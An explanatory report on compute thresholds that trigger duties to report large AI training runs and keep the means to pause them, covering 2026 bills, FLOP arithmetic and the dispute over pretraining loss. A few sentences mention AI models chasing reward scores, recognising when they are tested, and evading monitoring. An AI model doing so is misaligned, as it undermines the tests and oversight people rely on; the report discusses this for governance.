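# Reporting large AI training runs by compute threshold, and building the means to pause them

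## What is counted, what is reported and what a pause means

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. Lawmakers use compute partly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. Developers who cross a threshold may have to tell a public authority about a large training run. Bills introduced in 2026 would also require them to keep a means of stopping a model.

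### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. A training algorithm finds the weights by repeating the same steps an enormous number of times: the model makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next error smaller. A training run is the period of computation in which this happens. It produces a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy.

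The work begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and the algorithm rewards it for success. Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

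A rule that counts only pretraining compute will miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning used to add little compute after pretraining. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, described such later improvements as far less compute-intensive than pretraining, and noted that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, two models from the rival developer OpenAI, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan attributed the difference to large-scale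 reinforcement learning.

Both stages need a cluster of many chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), on a network fast enough for them to work on one run. Because the chips are all improving the same set of weights, each does its share of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others before the next adjustment. A developer therefore reserves a large block of chips for the whole run. Engineers also save a checkpoint at intervals, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume after a fault. Checkpoints also make it possible to pause a run without losing the work.

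Training clusters have grown quickly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, while a notable Google system of 2016 used 800 chips (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. Some developers rent their chips from a compute provider, so the company that controls the power supply is not the one that designed the training run.

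Training times have grown too, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 for leading language models, according to Epoch AI. But it also calculated that a run longer than about nine months is a poor investment, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a run started later would overtake it.

### Measuring a run

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second is then like the reading on the car's speedometer.

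Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than 3,000 years. Thirty thousand such chips would finish in about 39 days if they all ran at full speed. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the run would take longer. The largest run in Epoch AI's records trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models do not always take more compute to train. Kaplan put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP.

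A training run's total FLOP is a more stable measure than its duration. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs of that size each month. If the whole site could work on one run at a time, each would take about a day and a third. A rule that counted days would cover the original run but miss an identical one at Fairwater, even though both would use the same number of FLOP.

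### Telling an authority, and keeping the means to stop

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority that it plans or has begun a large training run, what the model is for, and what safeguards it has against harm, such as testing for dangerous abilities, limits on who may use the model, or security for the weights. The compute threshold only determines who must report. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating it as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, because training compute is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be.

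The duty to keep the ability to stop is different. It requires working machinery and procedures, and it can apply for years without anyone ordering a stop. Anthropic drew this distinction in June 2026. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company as writing that the world would do well "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic was asking for the option and did not stop its own training.

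An authority cannot pause a training run it does not know about. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model, but the order would have to identify the developer and the model, and describe with reasonable particularity where the danger lies. An official would struggle to provide these details without reports from developers.

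Officials could find large data centers themselves, since a site that draws as much power as a small city is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project follows construction through satellite imagery and permits. But a building full of chips looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Officials can see even less of what happens inside the companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and officials have limited knowledge of how developers build and test most advanced models, especially unreleased models that companies use internally.

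A report can help an authority pause a run only if it arrives before the run finishes. Notice at the start of a frontier run that lasts months leaves the authority time to ask questions, but a run that a very large cluster can finish in days would have to be reported before it starts.

A developer that finds something alarming halfway through its own training run can stop without reporting to the government, provided it has the means to stop. A reporting duty can also be useful even where nobody has the power to order a stop.

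### Four things people call a pause

To halt one training run, engineers save a checkpoint and end the job. The chips sit idle or go to other work, the weights stay in storage, and training can later resume from the same point. An order under the FRONTIER Act could halt a run and could also bar the developer from releasing the model or using it internally. A general pause halts every training run above some threshold. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023 called for all laboratories to begin a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No government had a compute threshold in force at the time, so no authority had a list of the runs that would have had to stop.

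**Switching off a deployed model.** Once a model is in service, many copies of it run at once, often far from the cluster that trained it. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and switching the model off means ending inference and cutting off users. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large companies that offer models to others to maintain the ability to do this. A shutdown affects users immediately, but training of the model's successor can continue. If a developer has published a model's weights for download, it cannot recall them, so it cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

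**A moratorium on building data centres.** Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June, as her office announced in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would forbid anyone to begin or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre, but it would not stop training or use. A facility counts as an AI data centre if it serves the development or operation of AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, together with either liquid cooling or server racks that can receive 20 kilowatts or more. New Carlisle has about 55 times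 the 20-megawatt threshold, so the freeze would also cover sites far smaller than the largest.

The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the climate or receive subsidies, and they would need to create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities. The bill would also ban the export of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

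Sanders's office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That description is loose, because every cluster already in operation could go on training. The bill would slow development later, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and developers cannot sustain that growth for long without new data centers. The bill also would not help an authority find a training run. It calls for quarterly public reports on each site's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages, but not on what the chips compute.

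The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that a moratorium would slow critical services, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and drain local tax revenue, as WIBC reported in *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. These harms, whatever their true size, would come from not building data centres. Halting one training run for some weeks would cause few of them, so the objection has little force against that measure. Resistance to construction has spread well beyond Congress. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums by March, and in November voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

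**A ban on a class of AI.** Unlike a pause, a ban has no end date. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, pairs the ban with a temporary pause on advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by ability rather than by compute. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Officials would therefore have to judge what a model can do, perhaps before its training is complete. The ban also differs from a pause in what happens to the model. The new regulator would supervise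 the destruction of a superintelligent system, whereas a company under a shutdown order from the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the weights.

### From the 2023 order to the bills of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold anywhere and required developers to report large training runs to the US government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a compute threshold for general-purpose models, on 13 June 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold in 2024, but the state enacted a different law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025.

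In 2026, proposals shifted from reporting towards stopping. The proposed construction moratorium came in March. In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed a British amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act followed in the summer, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to the U.S. House record of the bill. The proposed superintelligence ban came in September.

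None of these American bills has become law. Any that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress opens in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring reports that Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act. The firm expects the scope and timing of any legislation to remain uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

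## Choosing what triggers the duty: compute, chips, power, cost or company

Lawmakers who want reports of large training runs must first decide which developers have to file them. They could set a threshold for training compute, cluster speed, data centre power capacity or training budget, and require reports from anyone who exceeds it. They could also cover particular companies, regardless of what those companies are training.

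Four tests help compare these triggers. A developer should be able to tell whether the duty applies before training ends, while an authority could still pause the run. Outsiders should be able to measure the trigger, so that the authority doesn't have to take the developer's word. The trigger should rise with the model's ability or with the risk of harm. It should also spare people who have little to report, such as university researchers and small firms.

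### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute does well enough on all four tests to serve as a first filter. A developer can estimate a run's compute from the model's design and the amount of training data, and it has its own reasons to get the estimate right because it must reserve and pay for the chips.

A compute provider can check how much compute a customer uses without seeing the training data or the model's design. A compute threshold also places the burden mostly on rich organisations, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost of the chips at about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

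Compute is also hard to game. With a given algorithm, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, which is likely to be less dangerous. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer may be able to change it with little effect on what the model can do.

Compute's greatest weakness as a trigger is that it is linked to risk only indirectly, through three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, following regular patterns known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, though some abilities appear suddenly and larger models have done worse on certain tasks. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but the risk also depends heavily on how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well a society copes with emergencies.

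Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each step had a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73 in a simple linear model. The real correlations are unknown. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

They therefore match the burden of the duty to the quality of the measure. A crude measure can justify a light duty, such as notifying an authority or testing a model, because a mistake does little harm. It can also justify a few precautions, such as securing the weights, if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. More burdensome requirements need better evidence. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a thorough study of the ecological risk.

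*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the ideal measure as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, neither of which a FLOP count measures. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model raises the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

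But nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for AI, and a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, meaning limits on what a model can do in tests. Risk estimates would help set those limits, and compute would indicate which models need testing.

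Capability tests cannot replace compute as the first filter, because they require a model to test. An authority that waits for the results will learn about a training run only after much or all of it is over.

Part of the case for compute is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest share they knew of for a large model was about 14%. They already recognised that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

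### Cluster speed and power

The 2023 US executive order also had a trigger based on hardware. As Heim and Koessler note, it required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than a set number of operations per second, whether their owners used them for training models or for running them. With this kind of trigger, an authority can learn of a cluster before anyone has planned a run on it.

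A speed threshold is weak because a developer can make up for a slower cluster by training for longer. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days, at full speed. A cluster one tenth as fast would fall below a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, but it would finish the same run in 116 days, which is still a normal length for a frontier run.

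To catch every run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator could base a threshold for cluster size on the longest run that makes commercial sense, which Epoch AI puts at about nine months, or roughly 24 million seconds. Completing 10²⁶ operations in that time requires about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or some 4,200 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Real clusters run below full speed, so a developer would need more chips. Even so, the threshold would be a small fraction of the size of the largest sites, and would cover many clusters that never train a frontier model.

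A rule could count chips, but chips get faster, so the same number would soon provide more computing power. The 800 chips in Google's 2016 system were far slower than 800 modern ones. A threshold based on the chips' combined speed would correct for this, but the regulator would need to specify the precision of the arithmetic, because the same chip works faster at lower precision.

Power is easier to observe, since electricity companies know how much they supply and large sites are hard to hide. The proposed moratorium on AI data centres uses a threshold of 20 megawatts. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing capacity to electrical power, a 20-megawatt site would have the capacity of about 13,000 H100 chips, and a 50-megawatt site about 32,000. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the smaller site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at full speed, and the larger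 in a little over five weeks.

Power thresholds of this size identify sites where a large run is possible, but not whether one is taking place, since sites that do no training can draw as much power. Chips also do more work per watt with each generation, so steadily larger runs can fall below a fixed threshold.

Power is a sensible trigger for an environmental law, because such a law is partly about electricity use. For a duty to report training, power is more useful for finding sites whose operators have filed nothing than as a trigger.

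### Money and the company

A developer knows its training budget in advance, so lawmakers could set the threshold in dollars. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of $100 million would have covered much the same runs in 2024 as one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cheaper computing changes what compute and cost thresholds cover. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller companies. A fixed cost threshold still covers only big spenders, but the largest run a developer can carry out without reporting doubles about every two years. Which effect is worse depends on whether lawmakers worry more about overburdening small firms or about missing powerful models.

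Cost is also hard to define. The $70 million estimate assumes a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, and leaves out staff and all computing other than the final large run. A developer that owns its chips must decide how much of their purchase price to assign to each run, and one that rents from an investor may get a discount. An auditor could settle these questions, but only with access to the company's books.

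Annual revenue is easier to check, and a company knows it before any run begins. It suits a law such as the AI Kill Switch Act, because a company with high revenue probably has many customers and can afford the systems needed for a shutdown. But revenue is a poor guide to which companies train frontier models, because a new developer can raise billions from investors and train one before it sells anything. A threshold of, say, $500 million would miss that developer and, without a further condition, would cover supermarkets and airlines.

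Public users can also be counted only after a model is released. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses this kind of threshold, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute, which would help regulators catch the most widely used models after release.

Lawmakers could also regulate the developer as a whole. Much of what an authority needs to know, such as how the developer protects its weights or uses unreleased models internally, concerns the company more than any one run. A company-wide duty would still apply if the developer divided its work among several runs that each fell below a compute threshold. It would also cover improvements from reinforcement learning and better algorithms, with no need to decide how much compute each stage used.

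It is hard to decide which companies a company-wide rule should cover. If officials name the companies, they may overlook a newcomer, and companies will lobby to stay off the list. If the law instead defines them by a measure such as revenue, research spending or compute, the rule will have the same weaknesses as that measure. Such a rule may also require paperwork for small, harmless models.

Combining company size with compute avoids some of these problems. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, because a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The size test exempts small firms, so lawmakers can set a lower compute threshold without burdening them.

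### The dispute over pretraining loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a different measure. He wanted to use it to set shared limits on development, a more serious use than triggering a reporting duty, but the argument that followed is relevant to both.

A language model works through text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithm over a test text of N tokens:

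loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

The model must not have seen the test text in training. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, the figure that OpenAI published, is therefore the same as loss.

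GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. Pachocki associates these small differences with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began with a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

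Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

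One clear advantage of a limit on loss over a compute threshold is that it still applies when algorithms become more efficient. If a developer finds an algorithm that needs a tenth of the FLOP to produce an equally good pretrained model, its next run may fall below the compute threshold, but the loss will be the same.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902 for o3. But o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

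Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its ability but not a maximum. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's public index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

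A limit on loss might also change how developers train. Kaplan expects them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated tests partly support this concern. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, according to IT之家. That would be a reason not to push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. However, Kaplan warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to interpret. Anthropic also objects that developers could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways to train, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

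Kaplan's numbers are decisive against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside loss, so he had not quite proposed such a limit. He had also already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity.

Kaplan's comparisons also come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, observed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from data on 13 models that loss on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit on loss would therefore constrain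 developers more now than it would have in 2025. It is less certain that lower loss produced the breakthroughs in mathematics, because, as Mowshowitz notes, many things were improving at once.

Comparing losses across companies is harder still. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, and other developers use other texts. They also divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so two equally good models can have different losses per token. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data and already used the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the text. That would correct for differences in tokens, but developers would still need to use the same test data.

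Developers could still manipulate their loss on a shared test, and Kaplan warned that they would find ways to manipulate loss once a limit depended on it. For instance, a developer close to the limit could leave out training data that resembles the test, which would keep its measured loss high while the model improved at everything else.

The main problem with using loss to trigger a reporting duty is that outsiders cannot see it. A compute provider can count chips and hours, but only someone with access to the model can measure how well it predicts text. Developers can forecast loss before a run and track it during the run, so an authority could ask for it in reports triggered by a compute threshold. Counting compute from every stage of training would also cover the reinforcement learning that loss does not reflect, though it would not necessarily rank GPT-4.5 and o3 correctly.

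As alternatives, Kaplan favours scores on ability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These are better grounds than compute or loss for restricting a model, but only the measure of research speed could give much warning before a particular run begins, and it describes the whole company rather than that run.

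The table compares the triggers for the purpose of reporting a training run.

| Trigger | Known before training ends? | Measurable from outside? | Tracks ability or risk? | Who bears a needless burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by estimate | Largely, through the compute provider | Ability roughly, risk crudely | Few at first; more small firms as computing gets cheaper |
| Cluster speed or number of chips | Yes, before anyone plans a run | Largely | Weakly: shows what is possible | Owners of clusters that train no frontier models |
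| Facility power | Yes, often during construction | Yes | Weakly | Data centres and other sites that do no training |
| Training cost | Yes, from the budget | Only with access to accounts | Roughly, but less well as computing gets cheaper | Few small firms |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, where accounts are public | Poorly | Large companies that train no frontier models |
| The company as a whole | Yes | Depends on how the law defines it | Well, if officials choose the right companies | Covered companies, for their harmless models |
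| Pretraining loss | Yes, by forecast and during the run | No | Sets a floor under ability | Developers of strong pretrained models that are less capable overall |
| Tested ability | Mostly not | Only with access to the model | Better than compute | Few, but testing every model would be costly |

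## Calculating the compute of a training run

A developer can calculate a run's compute from the model and its training data, or from the chips and how long they run. The European Commission (2025) explains both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which tell developers how to count compute under the EU's AI Act. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which computation counts toward a model. Developers who decide differently can report very different totals for the same work.

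### Counting from the model

A dense model uses all of its parameters (essentially its weights) for every token it processes. Its training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the total FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the developer goes through the same text several times, every pass counts. The European Commission gives the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

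The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then carries the error back through the model, which takes two more operations per parameter, and calculates how to change each parameter, which takes another two. If a developer freezes some of the parameters, the algorithm skips this last step for them, so each needs only four operations, as Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre.

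Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The simple formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. This compute grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues give a more detailed figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low. The gap is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000. A developer training a model mainly on very long passages would need the detailed calculation.

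Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For these models, P should be the number of parameters active for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

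### Counting from the hardware

The other formula needs no information about the model's design:

C = N × H × L × U

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, L the length of the run in seconds, and U the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues.

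OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4's training run, but outsiders can estimate it this way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that the company used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 has a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 35%, the calculation is

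25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (8.2 × 10⁶) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The uncertainty about the number of days changes the total by only about 5% either way. Utilisation matters far more. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 3.7 × 10²⁵ at 60%. All of these figures are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator would not need to resolve the uncertainty for this model.

An official who knows the size of a cluster can turn the formula round to find how soon it could complete a run:

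L = C ÷ (N × H × U)

The newer H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters. The cluster in the last row is roughly equivalent to the New Carlisle site, if the whole site could work on one run.

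| H100 chips at 40% utilisation | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 700,000 | 10 hours | 4 days | 41 days |

Comparing the results of the two formulas can also reveal errors in reported figures. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B would need about 68 days to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the model formula gives. If Meta had reported a ten-day run, one of the numbers would have to be wrong.

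### Why the number format matters

Chips can calculate with numbers at different levels of precision. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but a chip that supports both can usually process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second. The H100's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and its 8-bit peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵.

The choice of numerical precision affects any rule based on the speed of a cluster. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at 16 bits, but about 50,000 do at 8 bits. A cluster of 70,000 would therefore exceed the threshold only if its speed were measured at 8 bits.

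When calculating a run's total compute, the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, does the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The reason is that a model's ability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues note that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

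The format still matters in the hardware formula, because H must be the peak speed for the format used in training. A developer that trained at 8 bits but used the 16-bit speed would report half the true total. When a run mixes formats, as many do, the developer has to calculate each part separately or use an average.

Counting every operation equally may become harder to defend. Some experimental models use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions, which take much less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest, based on energy use, that the 6 in the model formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. Elsewhere in the study, they recommend equal counting. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to measure the number of operations or the energy they use.

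### How accurate the estimates are

With the right inputs, the model formula is usually accurate to within several percent for a dense model trained on passages of ordinary length. The developer knows the inputs exactly but may regard them as trade secrets, so outsiders often have to guess. The hardware formula is only as accurate as the figure for utilisation, which Epoch AI had estimated for only 22 of the models it tracks.

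Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found a difference of at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates were 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold.

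The two methods can agree even when both are wrong. To calculate utilisation, developers often multiply the number of tokens the cluster processes each second by the number of operations per token, which they take from the model formula. If a developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result will be 6 × P × D again, whether or not P is right. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as measurements from the chips.

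The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%, and they should document their assumptions. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. Lawmakers could require a report whenever the top of the range crosses the threshold, but the Commission instead asks developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

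Rules can also let developers leave out small items. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the operations that rescale numbers between a model's layers. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless a regulator asks about them. In one of their examples, training a 405-billion-parameter model to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one 80,000th of the compute used in the model's original training.

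### What to include

Pretraining once made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Other stages can now use much more compute than they did, so which stages are counted can change the total by more than any error in the formulas.

The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as through pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives from this the general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly changes its weights. The Commission excludes tests of the finished model because they don't improve its capabilities. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude calculations that developers repeat only to save memory.

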